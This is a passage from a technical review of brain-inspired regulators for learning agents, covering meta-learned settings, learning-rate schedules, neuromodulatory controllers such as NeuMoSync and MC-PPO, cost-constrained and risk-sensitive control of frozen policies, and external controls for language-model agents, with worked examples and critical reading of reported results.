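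Schweighofer and Doya tested the method on a control problem and on a task with four images and two buttons. One button brought a gain and the other a loss, but the choice also determined the next image, so the agent sometimes had to accept a loss to reach a larger gain. The method found suitable settings in both tasks and adjusted them when conditions changed. Schweighofer and Doya suggested that dopamine's bursts and background level could carry the reward signal that the method needs.

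The rule can wrongly credit a random change when rewards rise by luck or because the agent has learned something. These errors cancel out over many changes, but that takes time. The rule also needs two averaging periods and three numbers for each setting it controls, so tuning three settings could require choosing up to 11 new numbers. Schweighofer and Doya themselves ask whether "meta-meta-learning algorithms" are needed. The method is worthwhile only if these numbers need less careful tuning than the original settings did.

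A later method, *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017), runs several learners with different settings and lets the more successful ones continue. It scores them on the overall goal of the task instead of the discounted reward that each learner tries to maximise. This matters when the discount factor γ is one of the settings, because a higher γ makes the same rewards add up to a larger discounted total. A regulator that compared these totals would favour a higher γ even if the agents behaved identically.

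DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) used trial and error on a much larger scale. It was the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set. Agent57 learns a family of policies, each with its own discount factor and its own bonus for exploring. Before each game, a controller picks one of them, treating the decision as a bandit problem (a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts). The controller favours policies that have recently scored well, but gives extra credit to those it has seldom tried. It ignores older results because the best policy changes as the agent learns.

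Discount factors in Agent57 run from about 0.99 to 0.9999, so the agent can look ahead roughly 100 to 10,000 steps. A long horizon helps in a game such as Skiing, where the penalty for missing gates arrives only at the end of the run. Agent57 can change horizon without relearning because it learns separate values for each combination of settings, whereas Schweighofer and Doya's agent has a single set of values that take time to adjust when the discount factor changes. However, Agent57 can choose only from settings its designers listed in advance.

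### A model of the brain's controller

*Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues, 2018) models a loop between the anterior cingulate cortex and two brainstem areas, one that releases dopamine and one that releases norepinephrine. The loop adjusts the agent's settings, instead of a trial-and-error search over their values. One part of the simulated cingulate chooses actions, and another chooses how strongly to stimulate the brainstem. Both learn from reward in the same way. The resulting dopamine changes the size of reward signals, and norepinephrine changes how much effort the agent puts into a task.

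Stimulating the brainstem reduces the model's reward, so the model has to learn when effort is worthwhile. Suppose success earns a reward of 10 and extra effort subtracts 2. If effort raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%, the expected gain rises from 4 to 8 − 2 = 6, so the agent should make the effort. If the task is easy and effort raises the chance only from 90% to 95%, the expected gain falls from 9 to 7.5. An agent that learns these values can save its effort for hard tasks without a programmer labeling them.

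The norepinephrine part of the model also sets the learning rate. It receives reward predictions and prediction errors from the cingulate and estimates whether the errors are noise or signs of change. Silvetti and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated subjects, who each made 432 choices between two options. The choices fell equally into three conditions:

- The options paid out 70% and 30% of the time throughout.
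- Both options paid out 60% of the time throughout.
- The payout rates kept changing.

The learning rate rose only in the third condition, as it does in people. The simulated cingulate was most active in the second condition, which also matches brain scans. However, the second condition was a mild test of whether noise could mislead the regulator, because the noise hardly increased. The variance of a reward that arrives 60% of the time is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, compared with 0.21 for one that arrives 70% of the time.

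The simulated subjects picked the better option 66.5% of the time when the rates were stable and 63.6% when they changed. Because these results come from comparing the model with people, they are better evidence that it resembles the brain than that it would improve an artificial agent. Its most useful feature for engineers is that the same parameters worked across all the simulations, which included tasks involving physical effort, working memory and delayed reward. The model can also send its norepinephrine signal to a separately designed network, which suggests that a regulator does not have to be built into the policy it regulates.

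Another group of brain-inspired agents plays Hawk-Dove, a game in which two players compete for a resource and each can fight or back down. In these agents, simulated dopamine tracks the expected reward of an action and simulated serotonin tracks its expected cost. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and losing a fight costs 10. Two fighters each win half the time, for an average payoff of (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A fighter who meets someone backing down gets 4, and two players who both back down get 2 each. If the opponent fights with probability p, fighting is better when

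−3p + 4(1 − p) > 2(1 − p)

which means when p is below 40%. An agent that learns to expect higher costs from an aggressive opponent can therefore back down at the right time.

The agents adjusted to their opponents and to changes in the game, and they also changed how people played. Against an aggressive version, people switched from repeating whatever had last worked to copying the agent's previous move, so they retaliated when it fought. A regulator tuned against a fixed opponent might not account for this kind of reaction. The agents' success doesn't depend on whether serotonin signals cost, and recordings of serotonin neurons suggest that it mostly doesn't.

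### Formulas for the learning rate

A designer who already knows what should determine a setting can write a formula for it and skip the search and the simulated brain. Lee and colleagues wrote formulas that raise the learning rate and the randomness of choice when the agent's knowledge becomes uncertain, and tested them on a task with five options. The average payout of each option lay between −5 and 5, and the payouts changed from time to time, after at least 500 choices. They compared the agent with two standard methods whose settings they had optimised.

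After each change, the regulated agent initially lost more reward than its rivals because it explored more. It then found better options and lost less in total. Its learning rate and the randomness of its choices both jumped at each change and then declined, as intended.

The researchers also gave some agents the true amount of noise in each option's payouts, and others the true values of both kinds of uncertainty. The more accurate information an agent had, the better it did. This is good evidence that the signal itself is useful, because the formulas contain no trained parameters that could account for the gain. However, estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, since the ordinary version of the agent has to train several copies of itself. The task was also very simple, and agents didn't have to recognise situations or plan sequences of actions.

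Njaradi, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, derived a different formula by assuming that fast learning takes effort. Suppose an agent with learning rate α has performance P, spends effort kα² at each moment, and tries to maximize the total of P − kα² by a deadline. Raising α now takes more effort but improves performance for all the remaining time.

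The solution follows from a quantity that stays constant whenever the agent follows the best schedule:

P + kα² = constant

At the deadline there is no time left to benefit from learning, so α should be 0, and the constant must equal the final performance, P_final. Rearranging gives

α = √((P_final − P) / k)

If k is 10 and the agent expects to reach a performance of 0.9, it should use a learning rate of 0.2 when its performance is 0.5, and 0.1 when its performance is 0.8. It should stop learning at 0.9. To use the formula, the agent doesn't need to predict how its performance will change along the way or know the structure of the learning network.

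Njaradi and colleagues tested the formula on a network learning to imitate another network and on one learning to recognise handwritten digits. In the first test, it matched the best schedule found by direct search. In both, it beat the best fixed learning rate, which is the fair comparison for a regulator, even when the agent's guess about its final performance was wrong by up to 20%. An agent that guesses too high spends too much effort, and one that guesses too low stops learning too soon. The researchers suggest that an agent could base its guess on memories of learning similar tasks.

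These results depend on the researchers' measure of success, which is performance minus effort. Learning uses an animal's energy, but a larger learning rate doesn't require more computation. As k approaches 0, the learning rate given by the formula grows without limit, which would make real training unstable. An engineer would therefore need to replace effort with a real drawback of a larger learning rate, such as the risk of damaging skills the agent already has. The exact formula also assumes that future rewards count as much as present ones.

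### Training the signal itself

The third approach leaves the formula to be learned. As Li and colleagues describe it, one network does the task and a second produces a modulating signal, M. In many such designs, each connection changes according to

change in connection = M × (activity before the connection × activity after it)

If those activities are 1 and 0.5, a signal of 0.2 strengthens the connection by 0.1, a signal of −0.2 weakens it by 0.1, and a signal of 0 leaves it unchanged. A designer can set M to something like the reward prediction error, or use ordinary training to find an M that makes the whole system learn well.

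Thomas Miconi and colleagues trained M in this way in Backpropamine (2019). Their networks produced modulating signals that controlled how their own connections changed during a task. These networks predicted text slightly better than standard networks with the same number of parameters. Nicolas Vecoven and colleagues (2020) used the second network to change how strongly each neuron in the first responds to its input. In simulated navigation tasks, their agents adapted to new conditions better than standard recurrent networks, without changing their weights during a task.

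Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, argue that several neuromodulators usually contribute to the same task. In their example, a dopamine-like signal for reward and a norepinephrine-like signal for flexibility together improved a network's performance in a Go/No-Go task, in which it must respond to one cue and hold back at another. When signals work together, removing them one at a time shows what each contributes.

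Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, did this for a system with four signals. NeuMoSync is designed for continual learning, in which tasks arrive one after another. Ordinary networks often get worse at learning new tasks as the sequence goes on, a problem known as loss of plasticity. NeuMoSync keeps two versions of each weight: a fast one, θ, that training changes directly, and a slow one, φ, that follows it:

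φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ

The slow version is therefore an average over roughly the last 1,000 updates. A controller looks at the current image and at a summary of every neuron's recent activity, and gives each neuron two numbers, a and b, that determine the weights it uses:

weight in use = aθ + bφ

Suppose the fast weight θ is 0.8 and the slow weight φ is 0.5. With a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron uses only the fast weight, 0.8. With a = 0.3 and b = 1, it uses 0.74, most of which comes from the slow weight. The controller's other two signals change how the neuron responds to negative input and add a constant to its output. Ordinary training adjusts the controller and the main network together.

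The researchers compared NeuMoSync with methods designed to preserve plasticity and with two that train on many similar tasks beforehand. In the random-label tasks, the network memorises arbitrary labels for 1,200 images and then starts again with new ones. The table gives average final accuracy, with the best result from each group of comparison methods.

| What changes between tasks | NeuMoSync | Best plasticity method | Best method with prior practice |
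|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for photographs | 64.7% | 38.2% | 21.6% |
| Random labels for digits | 58.7% | 36.4% | 20.2% |
| Names of the categories | 92.8% | 90.1% | 92.4% |
| Order of the pixels | 74.4% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
| New categories (CIFAR-100) | 78.7% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| New categories (Tiny ImageNet) | 86.4% | 84.3% | 88.2% |

NeuMoSync's large gains are on random labels, which few real agents need to memorise. On new categories of real objects, it beats the plasticity methods by a few points but loses to ANML, an older method that also uses a neuromodulatory network and trains it in advance. The results show that the signals can help a network learn, but all six tests involve labelling images, so they don't show whether the signals help an agent act.

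NeuMoSync's advantage builds up over the sequence of tasks. When the photograph network started from scratch, its average accuracy early in a task was 10.7%, compared with 12.1% for a leading rival method and 10% for guessing. After experience with other tasks, it averaged 16.1% over the same early period, while the best rival method averaged 14.4%.

The controller's behaviour only partly resembles norepinephrine's supposed role in relearning. When the task changes and errors jump, the average size of a falls sharply, so the network relies less on what it has just learned. But in the simplest form of training, a smaller a also slows learning, because each correction to θ is proportional to a. NeuMoSync's usual training method rescales its corrections, which weakens this effect. Even so, the trained signal does not simply speed up learning after a surprise, as it would under the uncertainty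 account.

### Biology or extra parameters?

A network with a controller might do better simply because it has more parameters. In NeuMoSync's main tests, the controller accounted for only 5% to 8% of the total. In a larger test with ResNet-18, a standard image network, NeuMoSync had 11.3 million parameters and beat a rival with 22.5 million. Parameter count is therefore a poor explanation for the gains. Extra computing time is harder to rule out, because NeuMoSync took 202 milliseconds to process a batch of images and the rival took 88.

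Ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system, help show which parts matter. The table gives Razavi Rohani and colleagues' results for random labels on photographs.

| Version | Accuracy over all tasks | Accuracy over the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full NeuMoSync | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Different controller that applies one rule to every neuron | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Controller reset after each task, with four times the training | 59.4% | 57.9% |
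| Controller without a shared rule | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Small vision transformer with no modulation | 60.4% | 47.2% |

The controller without a shared rule is also trainable but does much worse, so making a controller trainable is not enough. The benefit seems to come from learning a single rule that applies to every neuron. Resetting the controller removes what it has learned from earlier tasks, and the accuracy lost by the end suggests that this experience helps. But the reset version still scored far above the best plasticity method's 38.2%, so what the controller carries from task to task probably explains only part of the gain. Some of the reset version's lead may come from the extra training.

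The vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image in patches, did nearly as well as NeuMoSync on average, although its accuracy fell as the tasks went on. NeuMoSync's main controller is also a transformer, and it receives both the image and the neurons' activity. It could therefore be helping to recognise the image as well as regulating the network that does so. Separating these two effects requires a controller that receives only the neurons' activity.

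Another ablation removed the controller and let each neuron learn its own fixed settings. With only the multiplier a in use, accuracy on the test with changing category names fell from 78% to 12.5%, close to guessing. The drop suggests that coordination between neurons matters, but training may have failed in that version, which would exaggerate the controller's benefit. The score is suspiciously low because a neuron that learned to set a to 1 would behave like one in an ordinary network, which can do much better than guess.

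None of these ablations isolates the biological idea that a few widely broadcast signals can regulate a whole network. In the tests on photographs, NeuMoSync's controller sends four separate numbers to each of 210 neurons, or 840 numbers for every image. Testing the biological idea would require comparing signals that many neurons share with signals tailored to each neuron. If tailored signals do much better, the system's performance depends more on flexible control of individual neurons than on neuromodulation. Machine-learning researchers already had methods for such control, including one developed for answering questions about images, in which one network scales and shifts the activity of another.

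## What can a regulator change once an agent's weights are frozen?

Most of the artificial regulators described so far worked on agents that were still learning. Fumarola and Ruan state as a proposition in *Mood Manifolds* that if a frozen policy calculates its action probabilities only from the observation and its weights, no other number can change those probabilities, however strongly that number influenced training.

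Suppose a developer trains a game agent with a penalty of 1 for each collision, freezes its weights, and then raises the penalty to 5. The agent takes the same risks as before, because the penalty affected its behaviour only through training. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a forum post about the brain's reward system, similarly argues that a trained policy is specialised to one reward function, so it won't adapt at once when the reward function changes.

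The proposition rules out a claim in a second paper by Fumarola and Ruan, also titled *Mood Manifolds*, that an operator could switch one agent's behaviour by rewriting three numbers. The numbers, named after dopamine and serotonin, scale the prediction error, encourage random choice and penalise closeness to danger. All three appear only in the formulas that update the weights. The researchers trained a new network for each of 36 combinations of the numbers, and the networks behaved differently. In one game, the death rate was 12.3% with a high dopamine number and 1.3% with high serotonin numbers. These differences are between separately trained networks, so they don't support the claim about switching one agent's behaviour. The paper describes the traces in its plot of such a switch as "illustrative".

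The exploration knob in *Knobs of the Mind* works on a frozen agent because it divides the network's action scores by a temperature while the agent runs. In the paper's equations, however, the reward and caution knobs act only on updates that stop after training, so removing the caution knob from a frozen agent should change nothing. Yet Ruan and colleagues report that removing it raised the collision rate from 2.5% to 11.7%. Either their program differed from the equations, or they retrained the agent without the knob.

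### An agent that reads its settings

Fumarola and Ruan's solution is to make the settings an input to the policy. Their agent, MC-PPO, receives three numbers along with each observation: a reward gain, a cost gain and a randomness setting. "Cost" here is a separate score for harm, such as running into an enemy. The agent works as follows:

1. A network encodes the observation.
2. A small second network turns the three settings into a scale and a shift for each unit in the last two layers before the choice. With a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −0.2, for example, a signal of 0.6 becomes 0.7.
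3. The main network scores each action, and softmax turns the scores into a choice. Raising the randomness setting always raises the temperature.
4. Two further outputs, called critics, separately predict future reward and future cost. They guide training and don't choose actions.

During training, the agent plays each episode with a randomly chosen combination of settings. The reward gain ranges from 0.5 to 3 and the cost gain from 0.05 to 3. The training algorithm then judges the agent by

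score = reward gain × reward − cost gain × cost

plus a bonus for random choice that grows with the randomness setting. An agent that ignored its settings would do badly in many episodes, so it has a reason to use them.

Suppose a short route gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, while a long route gives a reward of 7 and a cost of 1.

| Reward gain | Cost gain | Score of short route | Score of long route |
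|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 19 | 13.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The short route scores higher whenever the reward gain is larger than the cost gain. The agent learned during training which kind of route suits which settings and doesn't calculate these scores at the junction, so this method cannot simply be added to a frozen policy. *Walking the Weight Manifold* (2025) instead makes the weights a smooth function of a signal inspired by neuromodulation. Training fixes the function, and the signal then determines which weights the network uses.

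A weighted score can also miss good compromises. A third route with a reward of 8 and a cost of 3 would suit someone who could accept a cost of 3 but not 4. No pair of gains would select it, because it beats the short route only if the cost gain is more than twice the reward gain, and the long route only if the cost gain is less than half the reward gain.

### What the settings change

Fumarola and Ruan tested MC-PPO in two games. In Pac-Mind++, the agent collects pellets in a maze with four ghosts, and in MiniHack-HazardRooms it looks for an amulet among lava, spikes and monsters. They trained each method 12 times from different random starting points, froze the weights, and tested the agents on unseen layouts. The table shows how successive sets of settings changed the results in Pac-Mind++.

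| Reward gain | Cost gain | Randomness | Average return | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 141 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 167 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 132 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 158 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 96 | 0.4% |

Most rows trade reward against safety, but the fourth beats the first on both, so the supposedly neutral setting in the first row was a poor one. The two gains are equal in both rows, so the rule for the short and long routes would treat the rows alike. The bonus for random choice probably explains the difference. Doubling both gains makes that bonus smaller by comparison, so the agent has less reason to act randomly.

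The researchers summarised each method by the area under its reward–risk frontier, the set of combinations of reward and safety that the method can reach. A larger area is better.

| Method | Pac-Mind++ | MiniHack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with no settings | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Settings used only in training | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Temperature only | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Agent trained to a fixed cost limit | 0.58 | 0.54 |
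| Settings added to the observation | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 64 separately trained specialists | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| MC-PPO | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The second row confirms the proposition, since numbers used only in training gave almost no control afterwards. But giving the policy access to the settings isn't always enough. When the researchers only added them to the observation, 3 of the 12 trained agents behaved almost identically whatever the settings were. The scaling and shifting layers reduced this to 1 of 12, and the full method reduced it to none.

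MC-PPO's lead over the ordinary agent is partly a result of how performance was measured, because an agent with one way of behaving can only cover a small area. The 64 specialists are a harder comparison. MC-PPO slightly beat them with one network, and the parts that read the settings added only 0.7% to its parameters. Its behaviour also changed more smoothly between settings. Switching between neighbouring specialists changed the action probabilities about five times as much as making the same change of settings in MC-PPO. However, the specialists covered only 64 combinations of settings, and Fumarola and Ruan acknowledge that MC-PPO was not better at every one of them.

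The next experiment changed the settings during an episode. When the predicted cost rose well above its usual level, an alarm went off and a controller moved the agent over ten steps from reckless settings (2, 0.25, 0.2) to cautious ones (1, 2, 0.4). In Pac-Mind++, the chance of a collision after the alarm fell from 6.1% to 1.7%, and the typical distance to the nearest ghost rose from 2.4 to 5.8 cells. In MiniHack, deaths from lava and monsters after the alarm fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, but the agent earned 9.6% less reward over the rest of the episode.

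This is good evidence that a frozen agent can become more cautious within seconds. It is weaker evidence that switching is worthwhile, because the comparison was with an agent that stayed reckless. A fixed setting of (2, 2, 0.3) had already cut collisions in Pac-Mind++ from 5.8% to 1.6% while lowering the reward by only about 5%. A fair test would compare the alarm with that setting.

Both games are simple, and their programmers defined in advance what counts as harm. MC-PPO also did better in a small pilot with two simulated robots, but real machines would have to infer much of what is harmful from near misses or human feedback. With a very high cost gain, the agent treated most nearby positions as dangerous and stopped moving, and with too much randomness it dithered in narrow corridors. Fumarola and Ruan therefore recommend limits on the settings. They use the biology "only as a naming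 guide", although separate gains for reward and harm resemble the opponent model of dopamine and serotonin.

### Setting the price of harm from a budget

In MC-PPO, someone has to choose how much weight to give each unit of cost. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit on average cost and has the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. The weight on cost is then a number called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) calls this multiplier a "penalty knob".

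Most methods adjust this price only during training, so the proposition applies to them: changing the multiplier later does nothing. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use it on a frozen policy. They trained an extra output to predict the immediate cost of each action, without letting that training alter the policy. While the agent runs, the predictions reweight its choices:

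new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost)

Here λ is the weight on cost. Earlier examples used the same letter for the penalty on variance. Suppose the frozen policy picks a risky action 80% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time, with predicted costs of 4 and 1.

| Price λ | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 53% |
| 1 | 17% | 83% |

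The original policy never takes λ as an input. This is consistent with the proposition because the reweighting is now part of the calculation that selects an action. The method could therefore suit a policy trained without a regulator in mind, as long as there is data from which to learn the costs.

The price starts at 0 and changes after each episode:

λ ← λ + η × (episode cost − budget) / largest budget

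where η sets the size of each step, and λ must stay between 0 and a fixed maximum. If η is 0.5, the budget is 10 and the largest budget is 20, an episode that costs 30 raises λ from 0 to 0.5. If the next episode costs 6, λ falls to 0.4.

Kwon and colleagues tested this in five environments, including a grid world with a hidden goal and running robots with a hidden speed limit. The frozen policy could already adapt using its record of earlier episodes. Adding the adjustable penalty, λ, lowered the average cost in all five environments but also lowered the final reward in four. The researchers also proved that, in a given situation, raising λ never increases the predicted cost of the next action. Raising λ has no effect if every available action has the same predicted cost.

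The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget, because the agent's predictions can be wrong and cover only the cost of the next step. It could enter a corridor that is safe at the entrance but dangerous further on. MC-PPO's cost critic predicts costs further ahead, but those predictions don't directly reweight the available actions.

A price that reacts too strongly to cost can also cause problems. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, if the policy's behaviour stays the same, the mathematically best price jumps from 0 to its maximum as average cost crosses the budget. With a budget of 10 and a maximum price of 5, the best price is 0 at a cost of 9.9 and 5 at a cost of 10.1. The paper smooths this jump by adding a penalty for high prices. *SGPC* (2026) notes that, in methods with multipliers, cost commonly swings above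 and below the limit during training. A regulator could cause similar swings in a frozen agent if it made the agent much more cautious after each high-cost episode and reckless again after each low-cost one.

Another approach is to train several policies and switch between them as the limit changes. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did this without retraining and handled different limits better than a method that takes the limit as an input. But with limits of 5 or 10, depending on the environment, the better of its two versions stayed within the limit in only 18 of 38 tasks.

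None of these regulators can give an agent information about a new kind of harm. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) notes that current methods adapt poorly when costs change, for example because obstacles move. The paper's agent adapts by relearning a single matrix of weights. This takes much less work than retraining the whole network, but it means the agent is no longer completely frozen.

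### Looking at the worst outcomes

A limit on average loss treats a guaranteed loss of 1 the same as a 10% chance of losing 10. If a loss of 10 could destroy the agent, the average is the wrong thing to limit. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) scores an option by the average of its worst outcomes. A risk level of 10% counts only the worst tenth of outcomes, while 100% gives the ordinary average.

Two options in an earlier example have the same mean and variance. The first usually gives 5 but has a 10% chance of giving 15, and the second usually gives 7 but has a 10% chance of losing 3.

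| Share of outcomes counted | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Worst 75% | 5 | 5.7 |
| Worst 20% | 5 | 2 |
| Worst 10% | 5 | −3 |

When one option has a rare windfall and no losses, and another has a possible loss, a very cautious agent chooses the first to avoid the loss. A slightly cautious agent prefers the second because it ignores the rare windfall. A designer therefore can't assume that a small increase in caution will move the agent towards the option without losses.

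CVaR can apply to the total for a whole episode or be recalculated at each step. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) explains that the first version is often easier to interpret, while the second keeps the agent's preferences consistent over time.

An agent that has learned the range of possible outcomes can change its attitude to risk without further learning. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues tested this in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a small grid world where wind could turn the agent towards lava. They calculated values for a light south wind, then kept those values fixed while testing risk levels in steps of 10 percentage points under other winds.

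| Wind | Best risk level | Failures at best level | Failures at worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong south | 50% | 4% | 7% |
| Light north | 10% | 22% | 33% |
| Light east | 90% | 34% | 49% |

They conclude that no single risk level suits every condition. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they ran only 100 episodes for each level. If the risk level had made no difference under the north wind, the results would still typically have ranged from about 20% to 34% by chance.

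The researchers also built an agent that sets its own risk level from how unfamiliar its situation is. One network learns to imitate another on the situations the agent meets, so its errors are larger in unfamiliar ones. If u is the error relative to its usual size, the agent uses

risk level = e^(−u)

An error a tenth of the usual size gives a level of 90%, and one three times the usual size gives 5%. In tests on simulated robots whose weight and grip kept changing, this agent did at least 14% better than the alternatives with four legs, but only matched the best fixed level with one leg. The fixed levels ranked in opposite orders on the two robots, which is better evidence than the lava test that the right amount of caution depends on the task. But these agents were still learning, so their results don't show how well the rule would regulate a frozen one.

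### A drone with a stress level

The regulators above respond to the present situation or to the last episode. *Bounded Adaptive Sensitivity Through Bio-Inspired Digital Hormone Regulation* (Zaidan, Jabeur and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower signal, loosely modelled on cortisol, to a simulated drone that monitors traffic in Bologna. The drone follows hand-written rules instead of a trained network. Events change its "mood", which determines which of eight patrol strategies it uses. The new regulator, the Digital Hormone Layer, changes how strongly the drone responds to events.

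Each second, the stress level changes as follows:

stress ← stress + 0.10 × trigger − 0.005 × stress

Heavy congestion, repeated emergencies, a low battery and frequent commands from an operator all act as triggers. A congestion trigger of 0.8 raises stress by 0.08, and half of that increase is gone after about 140 seconds. A second signal, loosely modelled on dopamine, rises when the drone successfully covers an area. Both signals stay between 0 and 1 and set a target for the drone's sensitivity to events:

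sensitivity = 0.57 − 0.114 × stress + 0.114 × reward

The target must stay between 0.456 and 0.684, within 20% of its starting value. A limit like this could help prevent the freezing that MC-PPO showed at extreme settings. Zaidan and colleagues caution that it limits the setting and doesn't prove that the drone will fly safely.

Stress also has a more direct effect. When an emergency occurs, the drone multiplies its detection signal by 1 + 0.3 × stress.

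In the hardest scenario, with five disruptive events, the regulated drone reached emergencies in an average of 26.8 seconds. The standard drone took 49.2 seconds, so the regulated one was 1.84 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of 1.91 comes from a comparison with a drone whose sensitivity stayed at 0.495, which took 51.1 seconds. The researchers added that comparison after seeing the main results, to check whether a lower sensitivity alone could explain them, and found that it could not.

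Changes in sensitivity don't seem to explain the advantage either. When the researchers held sensitivity constant but kept the rest of the regulator, response times hardly changed. When they removed the extra detection signal in emergencies, the drone took 22.8 seconds longer, which is about its entire advantage. The reward signal averaged only about 0.1, enough to raise the target sensitivity by 0.011, and the researchers claim no benefit from it.

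Even the benefit of the emergency signal may not depend on accumulated stress. Stress averaged about 0.32 when the drone detected an emergency, so the multiplier was typically about 1.1. A drone with a fixed multiplier of 1.1 might have responded just as quickly without tracking past stress. Comparing the two drones could settle this, but removing the multiplier altogether can't.

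## Can a controller outside a language model regulate how it behaves?

Developers who build agents on commercial language models usually can't retrain the model or see inside it. But they can run ordinary software outside the model that monitors the conversation and changes the model's settings between steps. In one test on four commercial models, a controller of this kind made replies calmer, but the test did not show that it works better than a fixed instruction to stay calm.

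### Settings within a controller's reach

Outside software can adjust at least five things:

- Sampling temperature makes the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) more or less random.
- Reasoning effort sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's guide for developers lists levels from "none" to "max", although not every model offers them all.
- Instructions tell the model how to behave.
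- Tool permissions determine which actions the surrounding software will carry out. For example, it might let the agent read files but not delete them.
- A threshold for asking a person determines how sure the agent must be before it acts alone.

Among these settings, tool permissions bind the agent more firmly than instructions do. A model can ignore any instruction it can read, as the consultancy Thoughtworks points out, but the software can block a command whatever the model writes.

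Temperature, the closest match to Doya's β, is no longer available on many models. According to OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes effort as the remaining control on Sonnet. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a user's table in which reasoning models generally don't accept temperature either. Effort changes how long a model reasons, not how randomly it chooses, so it can't replace temperature.

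A simple calculation can set the threshold for asking a person. Suppose a wrong action would do 50 units of harm and interrupting someone does 2. The agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 2/50, or 4%. After a run of failures, a controller could raise the assumed harm of a mistake to 100, which lowers the threshold to 2%. The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of its own error rate. Agents can also have options besides acting and asking. *Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents* studies agents in a grid world that receive ambiguous or contradictory instructions and can act, decline, or use more computation on the problem.

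### Random tokens and new strategies

The earlier examples used softmax to choose between whole actions, but a language model uses it to choose each token. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026) with four candidate tokens, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 means the model chooses the top token 45% of the time instead of 87%.

An agent built on a language model needs many tokens to express one action, so randomness in the tokens may not change the action. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) points out that a command generated at high temperature may only reword an earlier one, or may be invalid. The risk of an invalid command grows with length. If a higher temperature gives each token a 5% chance of making the command invalid, a 20-token command has only a 36% chance of being valid.

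The paper's alternative, DORA, prompts the model to list possible actions and removes any it has already tried in the same situation. It scores the rest by the probability the model assigns to their wording, then applies softmax to the complete actions. The test used Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, on a task with 500 choices between options that paid out at different rates. In the table, regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

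| Method | Choices of the best option | Runs that never chose it in the second half | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 10.0% | 90% | 90.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 13.1% | 85% | 86.9 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 67.5% | 0% | 34.6 |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 69.8% | 0% | 37.2 |
| DORA | 70.3% | 0% | 28.7 |
| Standard algorithm for this task (UCB) | 82.4% | 1% | 17.6 |

At ordinary temperatures, the model usually settled on a poor option and stayed there. Raising the temperature to 1.5 achieved most of DORA's improvement, and the remaining gap is not large given only 20 runs per method. Raising the temperature probably works better here than in most agent tasks because naming an option takes few tokens. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures that require longer commands, another small model scored 45.5% with DORA and 31.4% with a standard prompting method. That comparison doesn't show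 how much a higher temperature alone would have helped.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, compared random tokens with distinct approaches more directly. They had a small model write four solutions to each of many hard programming problems, then trained it on its own correct solutions. In some versions, the model first listed different approaches, then followed each one. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts solved a hard problem from two other collections.

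| Source of the training solutions | Problems solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.9% |
| Ordinary sampling | 1.1% |
| Ordinary sampling at temperature 1.5 | 2.1% |
| A tree of approaches | 6.7% |
| A list of approaches | 7.6% |

Sampling 64 solutions per problem at the higher temperature did no better than sampling four. This is indirect evidence about agents, because it measures what a model learned from the samples, not how it explored while acting. A higher temperature helped a great deal on the other task, planning the next passage of a story. At the standard setting, the model found at least one modestly useful plan for 1,921 of 6,295 passages. At a temperature of 1.5, it did so for 5,326, about as many as when it also built a tree of approaches (5,366). A higher temperature may be enough when many different answers would work, but not when success depends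 on finding the right method.

Temperature can also be set too high. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations between models, a temperature of 2 made the text less coherent. For some model families, the conversations at that temperature also covered an unexpectedly narrow range of ideas.

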